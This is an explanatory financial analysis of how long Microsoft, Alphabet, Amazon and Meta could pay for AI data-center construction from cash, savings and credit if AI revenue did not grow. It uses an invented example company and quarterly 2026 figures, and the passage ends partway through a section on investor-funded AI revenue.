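# How Long Big Technology Companies Could Fund AI Spending Without Matching AI Revenue

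## What would it mean for cash and credit to limit AI spending?

Training and running large AI models takes data centers full of specialized chips. Four American companies pay for most of them: Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon and Meta. Companies that build and run data centers at this scale are known as hyperscalers. At first, their older businesses, such as search advertising, online retail and office software, brought in more than enough cash to pay for construction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and the software company Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. It found that cash from operations grew about 23% a year, while cash spending on property and equipment grew about 70%. By the second quarter of 2026, the hyperscalers' combined spending had overtaken the cash coming in, according to the investment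 site Advisor Perspectives (2026). They have to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

How long could that go on if revenue from AI never caught up with its cost? This question is a stress test that assumes away the growth in AI revenue to find out how much of the spending depends on it. It is not a forecast, since AI revenue is growing fast. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the annualized revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew about fivefold, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reported that the hyperscalers were also starting to show returns on their AI investments by July.

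### The revenue-gap argument

The best-known case for a slowdown compares what companies spend on AI with what customers pay for it. David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has repeated one calculation since September 2023. Cahn doubles the annualized data-center revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, because chips make up about half the cost of a data center, then doubles the result so that sellers of AI computing and AI products can keep half their revenue as gross margin. This gives the revenue that customers must eventually pay to justify one year of construction. It was $200 billion in 2023, $600 billion in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* in June 2024, and $1.5 trillion according to Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*. The AI revenue gap is the difference between this requirement and what AI earns; Cahn put it at $500 billion in 2024. The $1.5 trillion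 covers the equipment's whole life, so over five years of use it comes to $300 billion a year. But companies that repeat the purchase annually will soon have five years of purchases to pay off at once, which brings the yearly requirement back to $1.5 trillion. On this argument, spending must slow unless AI earns far more.

Cahn's arithmetic tests whether the investment will pay off, but not who would bear a loss or for how long. A startup that sells only AI needs someone to cover its shortfall every month, whereas a company with a large advertising business can cover its own. Losses would force the spending to stop only if the money ran out or the people who control it refused to go on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more careful claim that companies "may sharply reduce" their investments if revenue fails to appear. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*,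 find that capital spending has outpaced revenue in some layers of the AI industry, but note that hyperscalers may still have strong balance sheets.

### Profit and cash in one invented company

Suppose a company called Alder takes in $200 billion a year, nearly all of it from advertising and office software, and pays $100 billion in wages, electricity and other running costs. At the start of the year it spends another $100 billion on AI data centers. Of this, $60 billion buys servers and chips that Alder expects to use for six years, and $40 billion buys buildings that it expects to use for twenty. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure, or capex. Alder's split is close to that of the real companies. The financial data firm FactSet (2026) expects computing equipment to make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026.

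Alder's accountants spread the $100 billion cost over the years the servers and buildings will be used, instead of subtracting it all from this year's profit. Each year's share is called depreciation. The servers add $10 billion a year and the buildings $2 billion. Equipment from earlier years adds $28 billion, for total depreciation of $40 billion. Alder also owes $80 billion at 5% interest and pays tax at 25%.

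| Line in Alder's accounts | $ billion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | Sales to customers |
| Running costs | −100 | Wages, electricity and so on |
| **EBITDA** | **100** | Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization |
| Depreciation | −40 | This year's share of past and present capex |
| Interest | −4 | 5% of $80 billion |
| Tax | −14 | 25% of the remaining $56 billion |
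| **Net income (profit)** | **42** | |
| Depreciation added back | +40 | A cost on paper, with no cash payment this year |
| **Operating cash flow** | **82** | Cash from the business before any capex |
| Capex | −100 | Cash paid for servers and buildings |
| **Free cash flow** | **−18** | Operating cash flow minus cash capex |

Alder reports a profit of $42 billion, but it spent $18 billion more cash than it took in, before any payments to shareholders. Most American companies calculate operating cash flow in the same way, starting from net income and adding back costs such as depreciation that took no cash, as US Securities and Exchange Commission staff explain in *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows*. Amortization, which EBITDA also excludes, is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents. The delay between paying for assets and recording their cost as depreciation also explains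 why the real hyperscalers stayed profitable while their free cash flow fell toward zero.

The delay has the opposite effect later. Suppose Alder spends another $100 billion next year, with no new AI revenue and no old equipment reaching the end of its life. Depreciation rises to $52 billion, and profit falls from $42 billion to about $32 billion. Operating cash flow, however, rises slightly, to about $84 billion, because Alder pays less tax on the lower profit. Disappointing AI revenue can therefore reduce reported profit for years without reducing the cash available for construction. The assumed life of the chips also affects profit before it affects cash. If Alder's new servers lasted three years instead of six, this year's depreciation would be $10 billion higher, though the servers would have cost the same. Alder would spend the extra cash later, when it had to replace them early.

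SEC staff warn in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) that free cash flow has no uniform definition, and that companies should not present it as cash they can spend freely, since many must repay debts out of it. Definitions of capex also vary. FactSet estimates that the four hyperscalers and Oracle will have more than $690 billion of cash capex in their 2026 financial years, but company guidance for the calendar year is close to $800 billion, partly because it includes some leased assets.

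The other is leverage, which is debt divided by EBITDA. Alder's is 0.8. Lenders like the ratio because EBITDA approximates the cash available to pay interest and repay loans. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which is a serious omission for a company whose chips last about six years. For the same reason, a steel mill is a riskier borrower than a software firm with the same leverage. Hyperscalers are becoming more like the steel mill. According to FactSet, computing equipment has risen from about 43% of their capex in 2022 to 60% now.

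### Where the money for construction comes from

Alder also pays its shareholders $12 billion, through dividends and through buybacks, which are purchases of its own shares. Its funding gap is capex plus these payments minus operating cash flow: 100 + 12 − 82, or $30 billion. Suppose that it takes $10 billion from savings and borrows $20 billion. Any company's capex must satisfy the same sum:

capex = operating cash flow − dividends and buybacks + cash drawn down + new debt + new shares

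For Alder, 100 = 82 − 12 + 10 + 20 + 0. New debt means borrowing minus repayments, and the sum leaves out takeovers and other financial investments. Economists use the same identity to study corporate investment. *Cash-Flow Sensitivities and the Allocation of Internal Cash Flow* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) uses it to trace where American companies put each extra dollar of cash flow between 1971 and 2011. When the extra dollar was temporary, companies on average invested 23 cents of it, saved 36 cents and used 32 cents to reduce debt. In ordinary times, savings and borrowing therefore absorb more of a temporary swing in cash than investment does. This is only a loose guide to the hyperscalers, whose gap comes from a deliberate rise in spending and keeps widening.

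Managers can change every term on the right-hand side. Alphabet has changed several at once by cutting its buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to zero and selling new shares, according to Dong (2026), in *AI“资本局”*, a Chinese-language account of Morgan Stanley research. In the same research, Morgan Stanley estimates that the hyperscalers' cash capex will exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, against about $1 trillion of operating cash flow.

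The identity does not count assets that other people finance. Suppose a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up for the purpose, borrows $25 billion, builds a data center and leases it to Alder for fifteen years. Alder can now use $125 billion of new assets, while its cash capex is still $100 billion and its own borrowing has not changed. In return it owes rent of perhaps $3 billion a year, which will reduce its operating cash flow until the lease ends. Fortune (2026) reported a study by the newspaper Nikkei that found $1.65 trillion of broadly similar obligations at American technology giants, more than the $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. The $1.65 trillion includes long-term orders for chips and servers as well as leases, so adding it to debt would mix loans with future purchases.

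### Ability, willingness and physical supply

People who ask whether companies can keep spending may be asking how much money a company could raise, how much spending its managers and investors would tolerate, or how much its suppliers could deliver. Spending in any year can't exceed the lowest of these amounts.

A company's debt capacity is the most it could owe before breaching a chosen limit, such as a credit rating or a ratio of debt to EBITDA. After this year's borrowing Alder owes $100 billion, so a limit of two times annual EBITDA would let it borrow $100 billion more, and a limit of one times would let it borrow nothing more. FactSet finds that all of the five real companies except Oracle have debt of about one year's EBITDA or less, so they would have room to borrow under the higher limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America also thought the companies had more than enough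 room to borrow, but that was in December 2025, before spending rose steeply in 2026.

Managers and investors may stop the spending long before the money runs out. In October 2026 Meta reported revenue and adjusted earnings above Wall Street's estimates, and held more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But its free cash flow had turned negative, and its shares fell 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reads the fall as a sign of growing concern about data-center spending. One day's share price is weak evidence of a limit, and Meta's managers said they would "continue investing aggressively". Still, the episode shows that shareholders can be impatient even when a company has plenty of money. AI revenue is the main evidence that the spending will pay off, so weak revenue could change the minds of directors, shareholders and lenders even if the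 company still had ample cash.

Supply shortages also limit AI spending, and money cannot quickly remove them. A usable data-center site needs a large power connection, permits, equipment and builders, and Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute. Cahn predicted in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* that many projects would fall behind schedule in a year when the big companies' demand for capex was "stronger than ever". Shortages also raise prices. FactSet attributes part of the 2026 increase in capex to higher memory-chip prices, and to that extent the companies are spending more without getting more computing. A company that cannot get its chips also keeps its cash a little longer, so it may look better funded than it would if its plans were on schedule.

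Some contradictions in the debate come from confusing these limits or different borrowers. The Information called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in AI construction. Its article was about a panel that included executives of Nebius and CoreWeave, AI cloud companies with no search engine or online store to support them. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI developers. It was looking at Anthropic, whose lenders had promises from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom to cover part of their losses. Both conclusions could be right, but neither establishes how much Microsoft or Amazon could spend using their own cash and credit.

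### Why compute forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasters who predict AI progress from computing power have to assume how fast that power will grow. Many simply extend a trend. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, sets installed computing capacity at

K(t) = K₀e^(gt), with g = ln 2 / 6 per month,

so capacity doubles every six months and grows 64-fold in three years. The equation has no term for money. Yet even if the price of computing halved every year, annual spending would have to double each year to keep that pace, which is faster than the 70% growth that Epoch AI measured.

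Slower growth in research computing can push back the predicted dates of AI milestones by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research computing. With OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that agents that complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The result depends on the strong assumption that computing power, not research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems could speed up that research without more chips, a spending slowdown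 would matter less.

For such forecasts, the growth of spending matters more than its level, and growing spending uses up credit much faster than steady spending. If Alder kept capex at $100 billion and borrowed $30 billion a year, its debt would take more than three years to rise from $100 billion to $200 billion, which is leverage of 2. Suppose instead that capex grew 70% a year, operating cash flow and EBITDA grew 23%, payments to shareholders stayed the same, and Alder borrowed to cover the whole gap. Leverage would reach about 1.5 after one more year and nearly 2.4 after two, when Alder would owe $358 billion against EBITDA of $151 billion.

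## How much cash do the four companies generate, and how much does construction take?

On the latest figures, Microsoft is the only one of the four hyperscalers with cash left over after paying for its data centers. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, its business generated $58.0 billion in cash and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). This was Microsoft's first quarter of fiscal 2027 because its financial year starts in July, but it covers the same months as the other companies' third quarter.

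Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in one quarter against operating cash flow of $42.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta spent $34.9 billion in one quarter, which left free cash flow of −$2.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion on operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months.

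In the table below, Amazon's quarterly figures are its twelve-month totals divided by four. Meta's operating cash flow is its capex plus its free cash flow.

| $ billion | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon (average quarter) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 58.0 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 |
| Cash capex | 39.4 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 34.9 |
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | 68% | 121% | 125% | 106% |
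| **Free cash flow** | **+18.6** | **−9.1** | **−10.6** | **−2.1** |
| Free cash flow over a longer period to September | +54.0 (nine months) | +19.7 (twelve months) | −42.4 (twelve months) | −1.3 (six months) |
| Capex plan for calendar 2026 | about 170 | 195 to 205 | at least 190 (estimate) | 135 to 145 |

Together, the four had about $175 billion of operating cash flow and $178 billion of capex, so they roughly broke even. The true deficit was probably larger, because Amazon's figures are averages over a year in which its capex grew faster than its operating cash flow. Its twelve-month capex grew 82% from the year before, while its operating cash flow grew 29%. If both grew steadily at those rates, Amazon had about $65 billion of capex and $46 billion of operating cash flow in the September quarter, and the combined deficit was more than $11 billion.

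Even with a total near zero, some of the companies may need outside money, since Microsoft's surplus cannot pay for Alphabet's servers. Using Amazon's average, the other three were short by about $22 billion in the quarter, before dividends. Microsoft had $8.4 billion left after paying its shareholders $10.2 billion, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company would raise money from other sources when the terms were attractive.

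Capex is also growing as a share of revenue. Alphabet's was 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Rijo. Meta's was 54%, up from 38%, based on the revenue Meta (2026) reported. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter was for short-lived assets, mainly processors.

### How each company counts capex

The companies count leases differently, so their headline capex figures are not directly comparable. Suppose Alder, the invented company, leases a data center worth $10 billion for ten years on a finance lease. Accountants treat a finance lease as a purchase made with a loan, usually because it lasts for most of the asset's life. Under Microsoft's method, Alder would add the whole $10 billion to its headline capex when the lease began. Under Meta's method, it would add only the principal it repaid, roughly $1 billion a year. Under Alphabet's method, it would add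 nothing, because the figure covers only purchases of property and equipment.

Microsoft reported headline capex of $45.2 billion for the September quarter, including $7.4 billion of new finance leases, but its cash payments were $39.4 billion. The difference is smaller than the value of the leases because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another. Subtracting the headline figure instead of the cash payments from operating cash flow would give a surplus of $12.8 billion, not $18.6 billion.

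Amazon's capex is net of proceeds from property sales and incentives, so it is lower than its gross purchases. Meta subtracts lease principal when it calculates free cash flow, and the other three companies do not. Meta's deficit is only $2.1 billion, so the choice of definition could affect whether its free cash flow appears positive or negative.

None of the four companies counts operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent, as capex. The rent comes out of operating cash flow instead, as with Alder's fifteen-year lease. Microsoft says increases in these payments already held back its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026.

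Microsoft's plan for calendar 2026 shows how much lease classification can affect capex. In April, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centers and offices would last from 15 years to 25. Accountants commonly classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three-quarters of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which its capex figure excludes.

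In October Microsoft lowered the figure again, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering some capacity. It expects that capacity in the first half of 2027. The plan has shrunk by $20 billion since April, but neither reduction came from a decision to build less.

### Plans for the end of 2026 and for 2027

Spending will rise again in the last quarter of 2026. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months, and Rijo calculated that its full-year plan leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three. That would be 23% to 42% more than it spent in the September quarter. Microsoft expects headline capex of more than $50 billion, up from $45.2 billion. Meta has raised the low end of its full-year range to $135 billion from $130 billion.

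The table's estimate for Amazon comes from subtraction. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the four companies expected to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026. Subtracting $170 billion for Microsoft and the midpoints of the ranges for Alphabet and Meta leaves at least $190 billion for Amazon. That is probably too low, because Amazon had already spent $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September.

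Figures for 2027 are less firm. Alphabet's capex may reach $300 billion, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has put off the details until the fourth quarter, so the number is better treated as an expectation than a commitment. Microsoft expects its capex to accelerate between January and June but has not given a total.

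Melissa Otto of S&P Global's research service Visible Alpha expects capex across the broader technology industry to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $404 billion in 2025, Gerut reported. Growth would slow from 96% in 2026 to 52% in 2027, but even the slower rate is more than twice the recent growth rate of the big companies' operating cash flow.

### When spending overtook cash

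Epoch AI extended its trends in combined capex and operating cash flow for the four hyperscalers and Oracle to estimate when capex would exceed cash flow. The quarterly totals start in the second quarter of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI counted cash payments and excluded new finance leases, because a company pays little when it signs one.

Steady percentage growth looks like a straight line when plotted as a logarithm. Epoch AI therefore took the logarithm of each total and found the line that fitted best by least squares, meaning the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Using its growth rates of 70% for capex and 23% for operating cash flow, and measuring t in years, the lines are

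ln(capex) = a + 0.53t

ln(operating cash flow) = b + 0.21t

where 0.53 and 0.21 are the natural logarithms of 1.70 and 1.23, and a and b set the starting levels. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow then rises by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or 38%, each year. The lines cross around the third quarter of 2026. Working backward, capex on the fitted lines was about 85% of operating cash flow in the first quarter.

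The crossing date is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The ratio rises 38% a year, or about 8% a quarter, so a fitted line that is 8% too high or too low moves the date by three months. When Epoch AI started its fit for operating cash flow at different points from early 2022 to mid-2023, the crossing fell between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter.

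Epoch AI also extended the trends for each company. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow. The projected dates when the others would reach that point span more than two years.

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Accounts to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative free cash flow over twelve months |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters of 2026, positive over twelve months |
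| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Slightly positive in the second quarter of 2026, negative in the third |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive, with capex at 68% of operating cash flow |
| All five, including Oracle | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero or somewhat negative for the four without Oracle |

The combined estimate has held up well. Advisor Perspectives put the crossing for the four hyperscalers one quarter earlier, still within Epoch AI's range. Including Oracle would deepen the deficit. The estimates for individual companies appear less accurate. Alphabet's first negative quarter came three quarters before the date its trend implied, and Meta's came a year before.

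This happened partly because spending sped up. Alphabet's capex in the September quarter was 114% higher than a year earlier, and Meta's was 80% higher, both above the group's 70% trend. Operating cash flow grew 29% at both Microsoft and Amazon, also above its trend, which helps explain why combined capex did not overtake combined operating cash flow much earlier.

The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of the trend. Epoch AI's dates are where two smooth lines cross, but actual cash flow fluctuates around those lines, so a company will often have a negative quarter before its lines cross. Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive over twelve months. It is too early to check Microsoft's date. The company expects positive free cash flow for the financial year ending in June 2027, which fits the trend but would also fit a crossing in late 2027.

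Epoch AI describes the lines as simple extrapolations. They do not include any effect of the new data centers on future cash flow. Operating cash flow could grow faster or slower than 23%, depending on how much customers pay for the extra computing.

### What one quarter can hide

Amazon's cash flow varies with the shopping season. Customers pay immediately, but Amazon pays many of its suppliers weeks later, so cash builds up during the holidays and flows out early the next year. In 2026 Amazon moved Prime Day, its large annual sale, from the third quarter to the second in most big countries. Amazon estimates that sales growth in the third quarter would have been about four percentage points higher without the move. A June sale also tends to bring in customers' money in the second quarter and leave some of the payments to suppliers for the third.

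Twelve-month totals remove most of these seasonal effects, but they reflect changes slowly. With capex growing 82% a year, capex in the latest quarter would be about 23% higher than the average of the last four. Amazon's twelve-month deficit therefore probably understates how fast it was using cash by September.

Meta took a charge of about $10 billion in the September quarter after settling with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. The charge cut its operating income from $22.9 billion to $13.0 billion, but the settlement reduces Meta's cash only when the company pays. Gerut reported that Meta would pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, with the amount depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

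The settlement's effect on free cash flow depends on how much Meta paid during the quarter. If Meta paid the full $10 billion, free cash flow would have been almost $8 billion without the settlement. If it spread $18 billion evenly over ten years, it would have paid only $0.45 billion that quarter, and free cash flow would have been negative even without the settlement. The second case is more plausible because the payments are scheduled over ten years.

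Capex was the larger cause of the deficit. It rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, while free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion. These figures imply that Meta's operating cash flow grew by about 9%, while its revenue grew 26%. Early settlement payments could explain some of the difference. Meta may have to make a larger payment later. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over its handling of users' data, equal to about two months of its capex. Meta plans to appeal.

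Profit would have been an even worse guide to Meta's cash flow. In the September quarter of 2025, Meta reported a net profit of $2.7 billion after $19.0 billion of income tax, but had free cash flow of $10.6 billion. A year later, its profit was higher but its free cash flow was negative.

Changes in the value of investments distort profit at the other companies too. Alphabet's profit fell partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on shares it owned. Amazon's fell because the previous year's figure included $9.5 billion of gains on its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its own Anthropic investment in the June quarter. Operating cash flow excludes these gains and losses, as it does depreciation.

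Alphabet's quarter is the hardest to interpret because its operating income rose 30% while its operating cash flow fell 13%. Cash flow fell mainly because of changes in working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business, such as unsold goods and bills that customers have yet to pay. These changes absorbed $17.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo. Without them, operating cash flow would have risen 34%, from $44.6 billion to $59.7 billion, and free cash flow would have been about $8 billion instead of −$9.1 billion.

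Some of the swing may reverse. Alphabet paid a net $3.7 billion in income tax, and its accrued expenses, which are costs it has recorded but not yet paid, fell by $1.2 billion after rising by $8.1 billion a year earlier. Both depend heavily on when payments fall due. The growth in inventory may last longer. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but its cloud business has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. A growing hardware business usually needs to keep more parts and finished machines in stock, so Alphabet may not get this cash back while sales keep rising.

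Operating cash flow can also make a company look financially stronger than it is, because it doesn't subtract pay given in shares. At Alphabet, that pay was $8.6 billion, equal to about a fifth of operating cash flow. Paying employees in shares saves cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company unless the company buys shares back. Alphabet bought none in the quarter.

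Over nine months, much of the noise in Alphabet's figures averages out. Its operating cash flow was $127.1 billion, 13% more than in the same months of 2025, and its capex was $132.0 billion, leaving a deficit of $4.8 billion. The positive twelve-month figure depends on the last quarter of 2025, when Alphabet had about $52 billion of operating cash flow and only $27.9 billion of capex.

That quarter will soon drop out of the total. To break even for calendar 2026, Alphabet would need $68 billion to $78 billion of operating cash flow in the last three months of the year, at least 30% more than a year earlier. In the September quarter, it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Together, these sales brought in more than four times that quarter's shortfall.

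## How much of that cash would remain without AI revenue?

The four companies' $175 billion of quarterly operating cash flow includes payments from AI customers, so it overstates what their older businesses could put toward construction. Without AI revenue, their operating cash flow in the September 2026 quarter would have been roughly $141 billion, with a plausible range of $120 billion to $154 billion, while they spent $178 billion on capex. None of them publishes the cash it earns from AI, so the estimate combines segment results and a few disclosures about AI sales with assumptions about the rest.

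### Profits from the older businesses

Companies report operating income, which is profit before interest and tax, for each of their main divisions, or segments, but they do not report operating cash flow by segment. Operating income is an imperfect substitute because it subtracts depreciation, which uses no cash, and does not subtract the taxes companies pay in cash.

Google Services, the Alphabet segment that includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion in the September quarter, about three-quarters of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capex. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and sells AI services to businesses, earned $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's total operating income was $40.6 billion, $9.7 billion less than the two segments combined, because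 of losses at experimental businesses such as Waymo's robotaxis and costs that Alphabet assigns to no segment. These unassigned costs include developing its general AI models and would continue in the stress test.

Amazon depends more on its cloud business. It reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income, and its retail segments earned the other $10.3 billion. Nearly all of Meta's revenue, by contrast, comes from advertising, so almost all its cash flow is legacy cash flow.

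Microsoft's accounts have become less helpful because the company now combines Azure with office software in a segment called Agents and Infra. In the September quarter of 2025, office software and other business products made a profit of $20.4 billion, Azure and other server products made $13.4 billion, and Windows, Xbox and search advertising made $4.2 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. A year later, Agents and Infra made $40.6 billion of the company's $45.9 billion profit, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*. If profit from office software and other business products grew 17%, like Microsoft 365's commercial cloud revenue, it reached about $24 billion, or just over half the company's total.

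### How much revenue comes from AI

Microsoft has disclosed the most about its AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11% of its revenue and more than Xbox brought in. Microsoft's last figure for all its AI sales was an annual rate of $37 billion in the March quarter, which it did not update in July, according to the Chinese news report *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (界面, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of that business at around 70%. If that share still held in the September quarter, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $14.3 billion. A share of 60% would give $16.7 billion, and 80% would give $12.5 billion.

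Alphabet and Amazon do not give a comparable total. A rough estimate of their AI revenue is the past year's increase in quarterly cloud revenue, which was $15.6 billion at Google Cloud and $13.0 billion at AWS. This estimate leaves out AI revenue they already had a year ago, but it counts all the growth in ordinary cloud services as AI revenue.

Microsoft's results provide a partial check on the assumption. Azure's revenue rose 48%, or $10.8 billion, to $33.2 billion, the first quarterly figure Microsoft had reported for Azure (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The increase is less than the $14.3 billion estimate, which also covers AI sold outside Azure. The assumption is therefore about the right size for Microsoft, though perhaps a little low.

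### How much cash each dollar of AI revenue brings in

Operating income is 39% of sales at AWS and 36% at Google Cloud. If depreciation takes another quarter of sales, about 38 cents of each dollar of sales goes to electricity, staff and other running costs, leaving 62 cents of cash before tax. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, about 50 cents remains.

A company that lost a dollar of AI revenue would lose 50 cents of cash only if it could also avoid the running costs. In the stress test, it keeps building and operating data centers, so many of those costs would remain. If all of them remained, it would lose about 80 cents after saving 21 cents in tax.

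In the table below, the high estimate subtracts 50 cents of cash for each dollar of AI revenue, and the central estimate subtracts 80 cents. The low estimate subtracts 50 cents for each dollar of total revenue from Azure, Google Cloud and AWS. Meta's AI sales are small and undisclosed, so the table counts them as zero.

| $ billion a quarter | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
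| Reported operating cash flow | 58.0 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 175.2 |
| Assumed AI revenue | 14.3 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 0 | 42.9 |
| High estimate of legacy cash flow | 50.9 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 32.8 | 153.8 |
| **Central estimate** | **46.6** | **29.8** | **31.7** | **32.8** | **140.9** |
| Low estimate | 41.4 | 26.9 | 19.1 | 32.8 | 120.2 |
| Cash capex | 39.4 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 34.9 | 178.4 |

Without AI revenue, the remaining cash would be about $564 billion at an annual rate in the central estimate, with a range of $481 billion to $615 billion. Microsoft could still pay for its capex in all three cases. Alphabet and Amazon would each fall short by more than $20 billion a quarter in the central case.

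The low estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because businesses were running websites and databases on AWS long before the AI boom and most would keep doing so. But some ordinary cloud sales depend on AI, because a customer that comes to a cloud company for an AI model often stores its data there too. Even in October 2025, Microsoft credited Azure's growth to demand for core infrastructure from its largest customers, according to VectorShift's summary of the results. Outsiders can't tell how much of that demand came from AI projects.

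The central estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it uses Amazon's twelve-month average and an unusually weak quarter for Alphabet. Without the $17.4 billion that working capital absorbed, Alphabet's central estimate would be about $47 billion, which is still less than its capex.

### Gains and losses in advertising and software

AI also affects revenue that the companies do not count as AI sales. For example, Meta uses AI to choose posts and advertisements, which can increase its advertising income. The table includes this income in the legacy business because advertisers already pay it and it would not disappear if AI services failed to sell.

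This choice matters most for Meta, whose quarterly revenue grew 26%, or $13.4 billion, in a year. If half of that growth came from AI and went away, Meta would lose about $5.3 billion of cash a quarter, and its legacy cash flow would be $27.5 billion. Half is only an illustration, because Meta also gained from ordinary growth in its audience and in the advertising market, and outsiders cannot separate the causes.

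AI can also reduce income from the older businesses. Google's Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and Gerut quoted an investor's fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on ads on Google's own sites rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The price per click rose 4% in both periods. Yet Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was increasing the number of searches, which was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Both could be true if AI answers lead people to search more but click on fewer ads per search. So far, AI may have slowed the growth of Search revenue, but it has not reduced the total.

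Microsoft shows little sign of losing office-software customers to AI. Its commercial Microsoft 365 cloud revenue grew 17%, although part of that growth may come from AI features. Its consumer products are weaker, with revenue from Windows licenses and devices down 22%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

Whether displacement belongs in the stress test depends on why AI revenue is missing. If customers lost interest in AI, search and office software would be safer. If AI stayed popular but competition pushed its price toward zero, the companies could lose existing sales without gaining AI revenue to replace them. A 10% fall in Search revenue would cost Alphabet about $5.1 billion of cash a quarter, assuming each dollar of lost revenue reduces cash by 80 cents. A 10% fall in revenue from Microsoft's office software and other business products would cost about $2.6 billion. Together with the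 $5.3 billion loss at Meta, this would cut the combined central estimate from $141 billion to $128 billion, and the low estimate from $120 billion to $107 billion.

### Revenue that investors pay for

Some AI revenue is money that the company receiving it first invested in its customer. Suppose Alder, the invented company, buys $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on renting Alder's servers. Alder's operating cash flow rises by $10 billion, minus the cost of running the servers, but neither operating cash flow nor free cash flow includes the share purchase. Alder therefore appears to have more cash for construction, although it has only received back the $10 billion it invested.

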